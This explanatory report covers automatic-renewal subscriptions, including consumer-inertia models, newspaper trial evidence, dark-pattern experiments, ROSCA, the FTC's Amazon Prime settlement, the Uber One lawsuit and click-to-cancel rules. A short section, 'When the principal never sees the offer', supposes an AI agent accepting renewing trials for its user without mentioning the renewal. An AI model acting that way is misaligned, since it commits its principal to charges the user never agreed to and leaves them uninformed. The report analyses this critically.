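*Automatic-Renewal Contracts with Heterogeneous Consumer Inertia* (Johnen 2018) models how a seller chooses which customers to design a contract for when some foresee their inertia and others don't. The contract has an initial price and a renewal price, and customers learn what the service is worth to them only after the first period. Attentive customers then always decide whether to stay. Inattentive customers make that decision with probability α and otherwise renew by default. When they sign up, they believe this probability is a, which may be higher than α.

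Suppose first that a monopolist can tell the two groups apart. Its best renewal price p for the inattentive group satisfies

p = c + ((a − α) / α) × G(p) / g(p)

where c is the cost of supplying the service, G(p) is the chance that a customer turns out to value it at less than p, and g(p) is the density of valuations at p. If customers judge their own attention correctly, a equals α and the renewal price equals cost. The seller gains nothing by raising it, because customers who know they will forget demand an equally large discount at the start. Overconfident customers ask for too small a discount, and the seller profits from the difference.

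For example, if the service costs $8 to supply, customers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $20, and inattentive customers act half the time but expect to act 60% of the time, the renewal price is $10.

In practice a seller usually cannot tell who will forget to cancel. Attentive customers can take the cheap first period and leave before the expensive renewal, so the seller loses money on them. To limit the loss, it raises the first-period price and lowers the renewal price, which gives some protection to customers who forget. If one customer in ten is attentive in the example above, the renewal price falls from $10 to $8.80.

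Competition can remove that protection. Rival sellers have to offer attentive customers a good deal anyway, so those customers may have no reason to take the contract meant for forgetful ones. Sellers can then raise that contract's renewal price again, although competition also forces them to return the profit through a lower initial price. Johnen cites research by Agarwal and colleagues (2017) on US banks, in which more competition led to lower initial mortgage rates and higher rates later.

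A warning at sign-up can also backfire in this model. Suppose it makes inattentive customers more likely to cancel and raises their confidence that they will cancel by the same amount. They are still as overconfident as before, but their preferences are now closer to those of attentive customers. The seller then has less reason to worry that attentive customers will choose the contract meant for inattentive ones, so it may raise the renewal price.

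### Whether longer trials put people off

Trial length gives sellers another way to profit from forgetting. Nguyen (2025), in *Automatic Renewal Trials and Rationally Inattentive Customer*, models customers who all know that they may forget and who choose how much mental effort to spend on remembering. The chance that a customer who wants to cancel does so in time is

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−sP))

where P is the renewal price and s measures how easy it is to keep the deadline in mind. The longer the trial, the smaller s becomes. With a renewal price of $15 and values of s chosen for illustration, a one-week trial might give an 8% chance of forgetting (s = 0.16) and a twelve-week trial a 32% chance (s = 0.05).

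A longer trial therefore earns more from each customer who would rather cancel, but customers foresee this and find the offer less attractive. The seller's best trial length balances the two effects. Nguyen's analysis also implies that if a rule made cancellation easier, sellers would shorten trials and might raise prices for customers who want to stay.

The theory needs some correction. As printed, the formula for the cost of attention produces negative numbers, so longer trials would make customers better off. Measuring the cost from zero restores the intended trade-off. The chance of forgetting also cannot exceed one half in this model, but inert newspaper readers failed to cancel in 85% of months.

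The newspaper data do not show the predicted deterrent effect of a longer trial either. Among readers offered a free trial with automatic renewal, 0.26% subscribed during the trial period when it lasted four weeks and 0.23% when it lasted two. A longer trial also gives readers more free reading, which may outweigh any worry about a distant deadline. Nguyen's customers do not take the extra reading into account.

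### Offers that people do not stop to consider

The newspaper's readers were well placed to avoid unwanted renewals. When the researchers showed the offers to 101 people in the newspaper's home market, 98 correctly identified whether a trial would renew or end. To sign up, readers had to create an account, enter payment details and then go through a page where the terms were available. They already knew the newspaper from its free articles, and they could buy a €2 day pass instead. The full price of €34.99 a month also gave them more reason to think ahead than a $5 app would.

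Amazon's checkout gave shoppers much less opportunity to foresee their own inertia, because someone clicking for free delivery of a kettle was thinking about that purchase. Shoppers who know they forget to cancel things can't act on that knowledge if they don't realise they are subscribing. The newspaper result is therefore good evidence about clearly presented offers but weak evidence about people who enrol without knowing it.

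People may foresee one obstacle and miss another, even when the offer is visible. *Buy baits and consumer sophistication* (Rodemeier, 2025) reports a field experiment with a large online retailer on rebates that customers had to claim. Demand rose when the retailer promised a reminder, which suggests that customers knew they might forget. Demand did not fall when the retailer made claiming more of a hassle, and Rodemeier estimates that customers underestimated the hassle by €20 each. Subscribers may likewise allow for forgetting to cancel but not for a difficult cancellation process. If so, refusals at sign-up would do little to discourage sellers from making cancellation difficult.

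Gym members seem to have made a different mistake, which was expecting to exercise far more than they did. Someone who is sure they will keep going has no reason to worry about cancelling. A newspaper reader who wants one article is less likely to overestimate how much they will use the subscription.

### When the principal never sees the offer

When an AI agent accepts a trial on its own, its user isn't asked to agree to the renewal. Users who know they tend to forget to cancel therefore can't use that knowledge to decline, which leaves them in practically the same position as users who don't foresee forgetting.

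If agents accepted the renewing trial for everyone who wanted it and never mentioned the renewal, the newspaper estimates suggest that the share of people at risk of unexpectedly paying for extra months could rise from the 4% who are naive to the 46% who are inert. This is an extrapolation from one newspaper, and it assumes that no person or software watches for the charge afterwards.

Sellers would also face less resistance from an agent that ignored automatic renewal. The newspaper lost 35% of its sign-ups during the trial period by attaching that term, but it would lose none to such an agent. In Johnen's model, an agent that signs up and never returns is as profitable as the most forgetful customer. An agent that takes the cheap trial and always cancels on time counts as an attentive customer, and enough of these would push a monopolist towards lower renewal prices.

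Principals can still plan for their own inertia earlier, by telling the agent never to accept anything that renews. But they have to realise that even a small errand, such as fetching an article, could end in a subscription. If the agent shows them the renewal terms before accepting, they don't have to anticipate this. That interrupts them, but it gives them the same choice that the newspaper's readers had.

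## How people are enrolled: disclosure, consent and pre-set choices

The newspaper's readers could turn down automatic renewal because they saw the term before they signed up. US law tries to give every online customer the same chance. Under ROSCA, a seller may charge through a negative option only if it

1. clearly and conspicuously discloses all material terms before obtaining the customer's billing information,
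2. obtains the customer's express informed consent before charging, and
3. provides simple ways to stop the recurring charges.

The Act does not define "clear", "conspicuous" or "simple". In its Amazon Prime ruling of 17 September 2025, the US District Court for the Western District of Washington took "clear" to mean reasonably understandable, "conspicuous" to mean readily noticeable, and "simple" to mean readily understood or performed.

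The first duty also requires that the customer see the terms before giving card details. Congress had reason to care about this order because some companies had found a way to charge people who had never given them a card number.

### Charging cards that customers never handed over

In May 2009, the Senate Commerce Committee opened an investigation centred on three companies, Affinion, Vertrue and Webloyalty, which sold club memberships through other companies' websites. Someone buying cinema tickets, for example, might be offered a cash-back award after paying but before the site confirmed the order. Accepting the offer enrolled them in a club run by a different company, often with a free trial followed by regular charges. MediaPost's *Senate Committee* (2009), a summary of the committee's findings, describes directions so misleading that customers reasonably thought they were finishing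 their original purchase.

Customers could enroll with another company without entering a card number, because the ticket site passed on the number they had just given it. This practice is known as data pass. Edelman (2009) pointed out in *Deception in Post-Transaction Marketing* that customers could be charged by a company to which they had never given their card details.

Well-known websites took part because it was profitable. In November 2009, the Senate Commerce Committee (2009) counted more than 450 partner sites, which split the revenue about evenly with the three companies. Eighty-eight partners had each made more than $1 million, and Classmates.com had made more than $70 million. MediaPost reported that the tactics brought in more than $1.4 billion in total.

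Almost no one received the cash-back award, although people who had knowingly joined for the cash would presumably have tried to collect it. This is better evidence of how many members wanted to belong than revenue alone.

The card networks could have stopped the practice earlier. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Visa, MasterCard and American Express kept processing the companies' charges until late 2009, despite many complaints and violations of the networks' own rules. The networks acted quickly after the committee's chairman, Senator Jay Rockefeller, contacted them that December. The three companies behind the charges then agreed to make customers enter all 16 digits of their card number to join. Rockefeller welcomed the change in the committee's *Chairman Rockefeller's Investigation Causes E-Commerce Companies to Discontinue Misleading Marketing Tactic*.

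The US Congress banned data pass in these sales when it passed ROSCA in December 2010. A third-party seller that makes an offer after another seller's checkout must now collect the full account number from the customer, along with a further click or ticked box agreeing to the charge. The three duties listed above apply more broadly, to any negative option sold online, including one that a shop sells to its own customers, but they do not require such a shop to ask for the card number again.

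In the Act's findings, the US Congress (2010) also said that customers expected a chance to accept or reject the membership when the free trial ended, and that the sellers took advantage of this expectation. Someone who expects to be asked may well think that doing nothing means no, so their silence is poor evidence that they agreed to pay.

### The same offer with a harder refusal

A seller can disclose every term and still make accepting much easier than refusing. Designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make are called dark patterns. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, measured their effect in an online survey by offering Americans a fictitious data-protection and identity-theft plan that participants believed was real. The plan was a free-to-pay conversion, free at first and then charged monthly unless the customer cancelled.

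The researchers varied how participants could respond. The control group could simply accept or decline. In the mild version, the first screen recommended accepting and offered "other options" instead of a plain refusal, so declining took extra steps. The aggressive version added screens about identity theft that participants had to wait through and a confusingly worded question about whether they really wanted to decline. Strahilevitz (2022) gave these results in slides for California's privacy regulator.

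| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who quit the survey as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral choice | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark pattern | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark pattern | 42% | 37% |

If 11% of people would take the plan when refusing is easy, then the design caused more than half of the acceptances under the mild design and nearly three-quarters of those under the aggressive one.

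Participants also seem to have paid little attention to the price. Luguri and Strahilevitz showed some a fee of $2.99 a month and others $8.99, and found that the difference hardly mattered when they used dark patterns. This weakens the case for relying on disclosure, because stating a price protects customers only if they take it into account.

In a second experiment, Luguri and Strahilevitz tested individual tactics. Hidden information, trick questions and obstacles to refusing were among the most effective at getting people to accept, while messages urging people to act now did not increase acceptance. Clear disclosure is therefore worth having, even though other parts of the design can defeat it.

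Participants with less education were more susceptible to the mild design, but other researchers have found no link between education and the ability to spot dark patterns. It is therefore unclear whether a rule protecting only certain groups would cover the people who need it. Only the aggressive design made people angry, so a seller that wants to keep its customers has reason to prefer mild pressure, and a regulator that relies on complaints is likely to miss it.

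No participant paid for the plan. People may be quicker to accept an offer in a survey than at a real checkout, so the percentages should not be applied directly to subscriptions. The comparison between groups is more reliable, because all the groups received the same kind of offer in the same setting.

### Pre-ticked boxes and real money

Political fundraising provides evidence from people who did pay. In the summer of 2020, several Republican campaign websites showed donors a pre-ticked box that made their donation repeat monthly unless they noticed and unticked it. In September and October, some of the campaigns changed the box to make donations repeat weekly.

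In *Dark defaults* (2023), Posner, Simonov and colleagues studied 14.8 million donations from 2.6 million donors to 16 large campaigns, eight of which made the change. They compared each of those eight after the change with campaigns that had not made it, over the same weeks. This removes the effect of events that raised donations everywhere, such as the approach of election day.

At the campaigns that switched to a weekly default, the share of donations that began a weekly series rose from 2.8% in the week before the change to 10.1% in the week after. Posner and colleagues estimate that the default raised $43.5 million by the election, or 10.6% of everything those campaigns received after adding it.

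Many donors evidently had not meant to give every week. The pre-ticked box led to an extra $2.9 million in refunds of weekly donations but had no detectable effect on refunds of other donations. Donors also did not make each payment smaller, as they might have if they had planned to give eight times. In a pilot laboratory experiment, about half of the people who bought something through a similar pre-ticked box did not notice that they had bought it.

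The refunds came to only about 7% of the extra money. This is a poor measure of how many payments were accidental, because some donors were presumably happy to keep giving, while others never noticed the charges or did not know they could get a refund. Complaints are a poor measure of unwanted subscriptions for the same reason. At least 56.5% of the weekly series ran until election day, when they ended automatically. Subscriptions have no such end date, so an equally inattentive subscriber could keep paying for much longer.

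Posner and colleagues found that the default had larger effects on people who gave less than $200 over the election cycle and on those who had never started a weekly series. Donors who had already made at least one weekly series of payments learned to untick the box, and by the fourth week the default no longer had a detectable effect on them.

### What disclosure can do without a better default

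Neither experiment directly compared a clearer disclosure with a safer default. Together with the newspaper experiment, though, they suggest what each can achieve.

Disclosure helps people who read it and can easily act on it, as many of the newspaper's readers did when they turned down automatic renewal. The default determines what happens to everyone else. For example, if a box for weekly donations is already ticked, a donor who overlooks it gives every week instead of once, even if the words beside the box stay the same.

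Improving the text beside a pre-ticked box would move some people from the second group to the first, and leaving the box empty would protect the rest. An empty box is only slightly less convenient, since anyone who wants recurring payments has to tick it only once.

Even when a box is unticked by default, a customer can misunderstand the button next to it and click without knowing that this starts a subscription. This was the central dispute over Amazon Prime.

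### How Amazon's checkout sold Prime

Amazon's old checkout could offer Prime several times during one purchase. A shopper without saved details first chose a delivery speed, then entered a card number, then reached a page about Prime. In the example the US District Court for the Western District of Washington described, the link for declining read "No thanks, I do not want FREE delivery". The wording made refusing membership sound like refusing free delivery, though some orders qualified for free delivery without Prime.

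The button on the earlier Prime page enrolled shoppers immediately, whether or not they completed their purchase. Shoppers who declined could see another offer on the final page, beside their order details. Clicking "Try Prime FREE for 30 days" on that page added the membership, and shoppers who changed their minds had to find a "Delete" link in the middle of the page.

In October 2022 Amazon introduced a shorter checkout that showed the separate Prime page only to customers who had saved a default address and payment method. These were the customers Amazon could enrol without asking for further details.

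Amazon also revised Iliad, its three-page cancellation process. In 2021, after the European Commission raised concerns, Amazon changed the "Cancel My Benefits" button on the first page to read "Continue to Cancel". It did not make the same change in the United States until October 2022.

### What the court decided and what it left to a jury

The FTC argued that Amazon's enrolment process had violated ROSCA since 2014 and its cancellation process since 2016. Both sides asked the court to decide issues before trial, which a judge can do only where the evidence is so one-sided that no reasonable jury could disagree. On 17 September 2025, the court ruled on the main issues as follows.

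| Question | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Does ROSCA apply to Prime? | Yes |
| Did Amazon take billing details before disclosing Prime's terms? | Yes, in violation of ROSCA |
| Were the terms clear and conspicuous? | Left for trial |
| Did customers give express informed consent? | Left for trial |
| Was there a simple way to cancel? | Left for trial |
| Would executives Neil Lindsay and Jamil Ghani be personally liable for violations by Amazon? | Yes |
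| Would a third executive, Russell Grandinetti, be liable too? | Left for trial |

The US District Court for the Western District of Washington ruled against Amazon on billing details because the company had collected the card number on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on the next. Amazon argued that it had not obtained the details *for Prime* until the customer agreed to use them for that purpose, which happened at the same time as the disclosure. The court rejected this argument because the statute requires disclosure "before obtaining" the information. Amazon could let customers choose a saved card, but only after showing them the terms.

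The ruling establishes that the sign-up sequence was unlawful, but not that any particular customer was misled. Someone who read every word and wanted Prime would have gone through the same sequence as someone who joined by accident.

#### Clarity and consent

The FTC first cited the sign-up pages as evidence that shoppers had not understood what they were joining. On the final checkout page, Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times and promised "no commitments". On the Prime page, it told shoppers that joining would save them money, even when their order already qualified for free delivery. The FTC also had a survey and expert analysis suggesting that some people had enrolled without informed consent.

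Amazon's own documents supported parts of this account. One included the admission that "customers sign up without knowing they did", and another described accidental enrolment as "an unspoken cancer". Lindsay knew that changes to the enrolment button had made sign-ups without consent less common, which suggests that customers' carelessness only partly explains them and that the button's design also contributed.

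Amazon's experts testified that the design made Prime's terms more noticeable and that shoppers were familiar with such pages. Amazon also had evidence suggesting that people who see a grey or blue "No Thanks" link beside an orange or yellow trial button are likely to understand that the button signs them up. Several employees testified that only a small number of customers had joined by accident, and Amazon had set up a "Shopper Frustration" team to improve the customer experience.

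Both sides could be right about some customers. The internal documents are strong evidence that accidental enrolment happened and that managers knew about it, but weaker evidence of how often it happened. Testing whether a typical shopper understands a page is also a poor way to learn about the minority who don't. With tens of millions of customers using the checkout, even a small minority could be a lot of people.

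#### Cancelling

An internal document described Iliad's goal as improving Amazon's ability to "retain members who attempt to cancel". That goal alone proves little, since a seller may lawfully try to persuade a customer to stay. The FTC's more revealing evidence was that many members who started the cancellation process but did not finish it used no Prime benefits for the following 90 days. Those who failed to cancel also did not click a button to keep their membership, and might simply have gone to another page.

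This looks more like members giving up on cancelling than changing their minds, although some may have been keeping Prime for later purchases. Amazon countered with evidence that customers could find, understand and complete the cancellation process, and argued that other digital services used similar pages. Similarity makes a process familiar but doesn't show that it is simple, because other services also gain when members fail to leave.

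Members could also cancel by phone, online chat, email or a help page. The FTC replied that few people did. The court thought this mattered because a jury could reasonably find that a method most customers did not know about was not simple.

Amazon also argued that ROSCA's terms were too vague to follow. The court rejected this, noting that Amazon had called ROSCA a "clear statute" earlier in the case. But flexible terms do make disputes slower to resolve. The dispute over whether these pages were clear and simple took more than two years to reach trial, and no jury decided it.

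### The $2.5 billion settlement

The trial began on 22 September 2025 and ended in a settlement on its fourth day, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a fund for refunds. It neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations, apart from facts specifically stated in the order. Lindsay and Ghani paid nothing, but they must obey the order for three years and Amazon must obey it for ten.

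The US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) sets out unusually specific design duties. For Prime, Amazon must

- provide a clear way to decline, without wording such as "no thanks, I don't want free shipping",
- mention Prime in the words that invite customers to sign up, as in "Join Prime",
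- show the price and say that the membership "renews", or use a similar word, on sign-up pages,
- remove the stacked pair of sign-up buttons, and
- let customers cancel through the medium they used to join, without making it difficult, costly, confusing or time-consuming.

The first two duties help customers who ignore the small print, who can still see that a button labelled "Join Prime" does more than choose a delivery speed. Amazon must also disclose all material terms before obtaining billing information, as ROSCA already required. If the FTC adopts a new rule on subscriptions, such as a click-to-cancel rule, its requirements will replace the order's conduct duties.

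These duties may not have changed much on Amazon's site. The company told AppleInsider that it had already made the changes, many of them years earlier (*Amazon ordered to pay out $1.5B to consumers*). If so, the order mainly stops Amazon from reversing them. Its spokesman said that the company and its executives had "always followed the law" (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers*).

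Opinions differed on whether the payment was large enough to deter other sellers. The FTC called the penalty its largest ever in a case involving an FTC rule violation. Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when it sued, called the settlement "a drop in the bucket for Amazon", according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025). Claims Journal's *Amazon, FTC Reach $2.5 Billion Deal in Prime Subscription Case* (2025) reported about 196 million US members and a monthly price of $15. The full $2.5 billion is about $13 per member, less than one month's fee. Comparing the payment with Amazon's earnings from unwanted memberships would be a better test of deterrence, but the settlement did not establish those earnings.

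### Who gets a refund

The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The case settled, so no jury tested this figure. Dividing it by current membership would not give the share of members affected, because it covers several years and includes people who have since left.

Spread over 35 million people, $1.5 billion is about $43 each, which may fall short of the full relief the FTC described. At $15 a month, a subscriber as likely to notice the charges as the average subscriber in the card-replacement study would spend about $68 on unwanted payments. This comparison is rough because Prime members may notice their charges sooner, and some paid a lower price.

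No one could tell from Amazon's records who had joined Prime by accident, so the US District Court for the Western District of Washington approved a refund scheme based partly on how much people had used the service. It covered customers who had joined through one of the disputed sign-up pages, or had tried and failed to cancel, between June 2019 and June 2025. Those who had joined through the disputed pages and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period after joining would get an automatic refund of up to $51. Others who had used no more than ten could submit a claim.

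Low use is a sensible sign that someone did not want a membership, but relying on it will misclassify some people. A customer who joined deliberately but rarely shopped could get a refund, while one who joined by accident, noticed months later and then decided to use the free delivery might get nothing.

Amazon began issuing refunds in November 2025, and claims closed on 27 July 2026. By September 2026, it had issued more than $845 million, according to the FTC. A revised court order that month extended refunds to customers who had used up to 20 benefits a year and made all remaining payments automatic, to be completed by April 2027.

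The revised order also raised the maximum refund from $51 to $200. According to Lake in *Amazon is cutting checks to millions of customers*, the extra money will go only to customers who accepted an earlier refund, and only if the total accepted by February 2027 falls short of a required amount.

People can miss out on refunds for the same reasons they fail to cancel. Under the original scheme, customers in the claims group could lose their refund if they didn't claim it, and Amazon would get back any money left over once customers had received at least $1 billion. Automatic payments remove the need to claim, but each payment expires after 60 days, so people who overlooked the charges could also overlook the cheque and lose their refund.

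### The pause that a saved card removes

The membership clubs of 2009 received card numbers from another company, while Amazon Prime used details that customers had given Amazon directly. In both cases, customers could sign up without getting out a card.

Entering a card number takes a little time and makes it obvious that a payment is involved. A request for card details would surprise someone who thinks they are choosing free delivery, and they might stop to read the page. When the seller already has those details, a click can start a paid subscription before the customer notices anything wrong. The terms may be on the screen, but the customer has no particular reason to look for them.

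ROSCA first requires sellers to disclose the terms before they obtain a customer's billing information. This works well when a new customer on a subscription-only site reads the offer and then decides whether to enter a card number, but less well in a shop where the customer saved a card years ago. The court's solution was to let customers select a saved card after seeing the terms, so that they still make a separate decision without retyping the number.

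The evidence that such a pause protects people is mostly indirect. The card-replacement study also suggests that it does, but the subscribers in that study were renewing rather than joining. The newspaper experiment might have tested this more directly if its main analysis had included the group that could skip the payment details. A useful experiment would show everyone the same terms and vary only whether they had to enter card details, confirm a saved card or do neither.

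Confirming a saved card would take customers very little effort, since they would do it once per subscription rather than once per purchase. People could still click the confirmation button without reading it, but this would be less likely if the button named the subscription and its price.

An AI agent with access to its principal's card can enter even the full number without noticeable effort, so a card form would prompt the principal to reconsider only if the agent stopped there and asked.

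## Cancelling: what click-to-cancel rules require and what they can achieve

A customer who notices a charge and decides to stop it keeps paying until the cancellation goes through. Sellers can obstruct cancellation in four main ways. They can require customers to cancel through a different channel from the one they used to sign up, such as by phone for a subscription sold online. They can add screens to the cancellation process, and they can make retention offers, usually a discount or a pause, that the customer has to refuse before continuing. They can also set a notice deadline, so that someone who cancels the day before renewal pays for another period.

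Click-to-cancel rules, which require cancelling to be at least as easy as signing up, most directly address the cancellation channel and the extra screens. The FTC's lawsuit against Uber involves all four obstacles.

### Twelve actions to leave Uber One

Uber One gives members discounts on rides and deliveries for $9.99 a month or $96 a year. Uber had enrolled more than 28.7 million people by September 2024, according to the FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026). Someone booking a ride could join by ticking a box and tapping "Start saving". The FTC alleges that members had to take at least 12 actions on seven screens to cancel.

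| Screen | What the member had to do |
|---|---|
| Home | Open the app, tap "Account" |
| Account | Scroll down, tap "Uber One" |
| Uber One | Scroll down, tap "Manage membership" |
| Manage membership | Scroll down, tap "End membership" |
| Survey | Choose one of six reasons, tap "Continue" |
| Offer to pause | Tap "No thanks" |
| Offer of a discount | Tap "End Uber One" |

The total of 12 seems to include opening the app and three scrolls, which makes the process sound a little worse than it was. The last three screens matter more, because members reached them only after tapping "End membership". On the survey page, "Keep Uber One" was in a bright box, while "Continue" was dark grey on black. The button to continue cancelling was the upper one on that page and the lower one on the next, so a member who tapped the same spot twice would pause the membership instead of ending it, and Uber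 would start billing again a month later.

Small obstacles add up. If a hypothetical 3% of members gave up or tapped the wrong button on each screen, 19% would fail to get through seven screens and 50% would fail to get through 23. The FTC counted 23 screens for some members who tried to cancel close to their billing date.

### The last 48 hours

Uber told members, in small print at sign-up, to cancel at least 48 hours before the billing date. For much of the period covered by the FTC's complaint, members who missed that deadline could not see the "End membership" button. When the button was visible, the cancellation process ended on a page suggesting that members could save $25 a month by staying. Tapping "Close" there often sent them back to a survey from earlier in the process.

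The same page advised members to contact support, but the FTC alleges that Uber added directions for doing so only after learning that it was under investigation. Going through the loop once and then finding the support form took as many as 32 actions on 23 screens, and some members then waited up to a day for a reply. A shorter route through the help menu took 14 actions on 10 screens, but members were likely to take the longer one because Uber's own instructions sent them to the in-app process first.

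For these members, the deadline may have mattered more than the screens. According to the FTC, Uber billed people 24 to 48 hours before the date it had given them, and still charged those who reached support and cancelled in that window. A trial member told that billing would start on the 30th could be charged on the 28th.

From 2022, members who cancelled a free trial lost their benefits immediately. Uber adopted this policy to "minimize the number of early quitters". It gave anyone who wanted to use the whole trial a reason to wait until the last days, when it was too late to avoid the charge.

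The FTC also cites Uber's internal testing, in which 85% of paying members who wanted to cancel would not have kept the service even for $1. If that is right, a discount could have helped few of them, and most charges after a failed attempt to cancel were unwanted.

### Uber's reply and the state of the case

Uber says its sign-up and cancellation steps are lawful and easy to follow, and denies charging anyone without their consent, according to FOX LA's *FTC Uber lawsuit*. In court, it argued that members could start cancelling at any time, and that a charge in the last 48 hours of a membership period was the regular price of the next period, not an extra fee.

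On 10 April 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed most of the challenged claims against Uber to proceed in its *Order on Motion to Dismiss*. The court had to treat the FTC's allegations as true at that stage, so the ruling shows what could be unlawful if the FTC proves it but does not establish what Uber did.

The court thought people could reasonably call the charge an additional fee, since they were paying for a period that had not begun and that they did not want. It also noted that Uber set the cancellation deadline in hours but gave no time of day for billing, so members could not tell exactly when the deadline fell. The court considered "in the app" an inadequate instruction for cancelling, because the button was hard to find and members could not cancel in the app without customer service in the final 48 hours.

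Uber also argued, as Amazon had, that ROSCA did not apply because people join by clicking. The court noted that Uber had left out the words "or to cancel the agreement" when it quoted the legal definition of a negative option, and called the omission "damaging to Uber's credibility". The court did dismiss the claim that Uber's promise of free delivery on "eligible" orders was misleading.

The FTC, 21 states and the District of Columbia filed a new version of their complaint against Uber on 1 May 2026. A magistrate judge later refused Uber more time to hand over data, saying that it "has been in nonstop violation" of a court deadline (Law360's *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight*). The Alameda County District Attorney's Office gave the trial date as February 2027 in *DA Ursula Jones Dickson Announces Lawsuit Against Uber Technologies, Inc* (December 2025). Amazon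 settled before a jury could decide whether its three-page cancellation process was simple, so neither case has yet produced a verdict on how many screens are too many.

### The FTC's rule, from 1973 to 2026

ROSCA already requires a simple way to cancel, but it doesn't define "simple" and applies only online. A formal FTC rule could add detail and cover every kind of sale.

The FTC wrote its 1973 rule for book clubs and similar plans. Sellers must disclose seven terms, including any minimum purchase and the right to cancel, and give members at least ten days to reject each item. They must promptly honour a written cancellation from any member who has met the minimum.

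The FTC reviewed the rule between 2009 and 2014 and found that most of its enforcement concerned practices the rule did not cover, such as trial conversions. It decided not to extend the rule, because ROSCA and the Telemarketing Sales Rule might prove adequate. At that time, it could also win refunds under another part of the FTC Act. The Supreme Court ended that in 2021. This made a rule more valuable, because a seller who breaks one can have to pay refunds and civil penalties.

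By then the FTC had started again. It asked for comments in 2019, proposed a new rule in 2023, received more than 16,000 responses and adopted the final version in October 2024. The rule covered negative options in all media, and the FTC summarises its four main requirements. A seller had to

- avoid misrepresenting any material fact,
- show the key terms immediately beside the button or other means of agreeing,
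- obtain consent to the negative option separately from the rest of the sale, and
- offer a way to cancel that was "at least as easy to use" as the way to join, and that stopped charges immediately.

A seller also could not require someone who had joined online to talk to an employee or a chatbot to cancel, unless joining had required it too. For people who had joined in person, the seller had to offer a way to cancel online or by telephone.

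The final rule dropped two requirements from the 2023 proposal. Sellers would have had to send yearly reminders for subscriptions to anything other than physical goods. They would also have had to ask whether customers wanted to hear retention offers, which the industry calls "saves", before making them. The final rule allowed these offers as long as they did not undermine simple cancellation, as Kelley Drye explains. Dropping the reminders was the bigger loss for inattentive customers, because the reminders would have told them they were still paying.

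#### Why the court struck the rule down

Before the FTC adopts a rule with an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, it must publish a preliminary analysis comparing the rule's likely costs and benefits with those of alternatives. In 2023 the FTC decided that its proposal fell below that threshold. One of the agency's administrative law judges disagreed in early 2024 and called the FTC's cost estimate "clearly unrealistically low", according to the law firm Manatt's *Eighth Circuit Vacates the FTC's Recently Amended Negative Option Rule*. A rule that covers the whole economy can easily reach the threshold. For example, if 100,000 sellers each spent $1,000 on changing their websites and training staff, the total would be $100 million.

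The FTC included a final analysis when it adopted the rule, but it never published the preliminary one. The US Chamber of Commerce and associations of alarm companies, newspapers, cable operators and online advertisers were among the industry groups that challenged the rule in court. The law firm Benesch lists their three grounds: the FTC had not described the unfair practices specifically enough or shown that they were widespread, it had skipped the preliminary analysis, and the rule was too broad. The FTC replied that it had not needed a preliminary analysis and that any error in omitting it was harmless.

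The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit accepted the second ground. On 8 July 2025, in *Custom Communications, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2025), it struck down the entire rule, which brought the 1973 version back into force. Sellers would have had to comply in full six days later, as the law firm Covington noted in *Eighth Circuit Vacates FTC Negative Option Rule* (2025). Because the ground was procedural, the decision does not prevent the FTC from adopting the same cancellation requirement again after doing the analysis.

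#### Starting again

The FTC did not appeal. In March 2026 it asked the public whether it should write a new rule, and it requested far more data than before. Its questions included how long cancelling takes online, by phone and in person, for the average customer and for faster and slower ones. It also asked how many people accept retention offers, how much they save, and whether some industries should be exempt.

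The comment period closed on 13 April. *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026), from the technology site TechSpot, reports that the agency planned to review the comments in July but had not announced a replacement rule by 2 October. The previous attempt took five years from the first request for comments to the final rule, and at the same pace the next rule would arrive in 2031.

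### Rules in New York City, California, Germany and the EU

Other governments have already adopted their own rules. New York City's rule, the first of its kind from a US city, took effect on 1 October 2026. California tightened its Automatic Renewal Law for contracts made, amended or extended from 1 July 2025. Germany has required a cancellation button since 1 July 2022, under section 312k of its Civil Code. Directive (EU) 2023/2673 requires a similar-looking button across the European Union from 19 June 2026, but for a different purpose.

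| Place | What the seller must offer | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | Simple cancellation by the method used to sign up; price, renewal terms and ways to cancel explained before payment details | The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| California | Online cancellation for anyone who joined online; a cancel button displayed beside any online retention offer | The attorney general and local prosecutors; customers can also sue under other state consumer laws |
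| Germany | A cancellation button on any website that sells ongoing paid contracts to consumers, followed by a confirmation page | Mainly consumer associations and competitors, through the courts |
| European Union | A button for withdrawing from an online contract during the cooling-off period, normally 14 days | National authorities and courts |

The EU button lets people undo a purchase, such as a mistaken sign-up, within two weeks. It doesn't help someone who notices a forgotten subscription in its sixth month.

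The German button works at any stage of a contract, although it doesn't shorten any notice period the customer has agreed to. It opens a page where the customer enters their name, the contract and the date it should end, and a second button sends the notice. The seller must immediately confirm receipt. If the seller doesn't provide the buttons and page, the customer can end the contract at any time without notice. This gives customers a remedy even if no authority investigates the seller.

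California permits retention offers but makes them easier to refuse. An online seller may offer a discount only alongside a prominent button for completing the cancellation. On the phone, a seller must first tell customers that they can complete the cancellation at any time by saying they want to cancel. Uber's discount page had an "End Uber One" button, but the earlier survey and pause pages only let members continue to the next screen.

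New York City's standard, that customers must be able to cancel the way they signed up, is simple to explain but protects people less when signing up was itself inconvenient. A member who joined a gym at its front desk and then moved to another city would gain little from a right to cancel at that desk. The FTC's 2024 rule avoided this problem by also requiring a remote option. New York City can order restitution and impose fines of $525 for a first offence, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for later ones.

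### What the rules have changed so far

New York City forecasts that its rule will save residents between $21.5 million and $162.5 million a year. With about 8.5 million residents, that is roughly $2.50 to $19 each.

There seem to be no published before-and-after measurements of how any of these rules affected cancellations or prices, and no reliable figures for how many sellers comply. The New York City and EU requirements are too new to have produced much data. California's limits on retention offers are older, but in March 2026 the FTC was still asking whether such laws had led sellers to make more or fewer offers.

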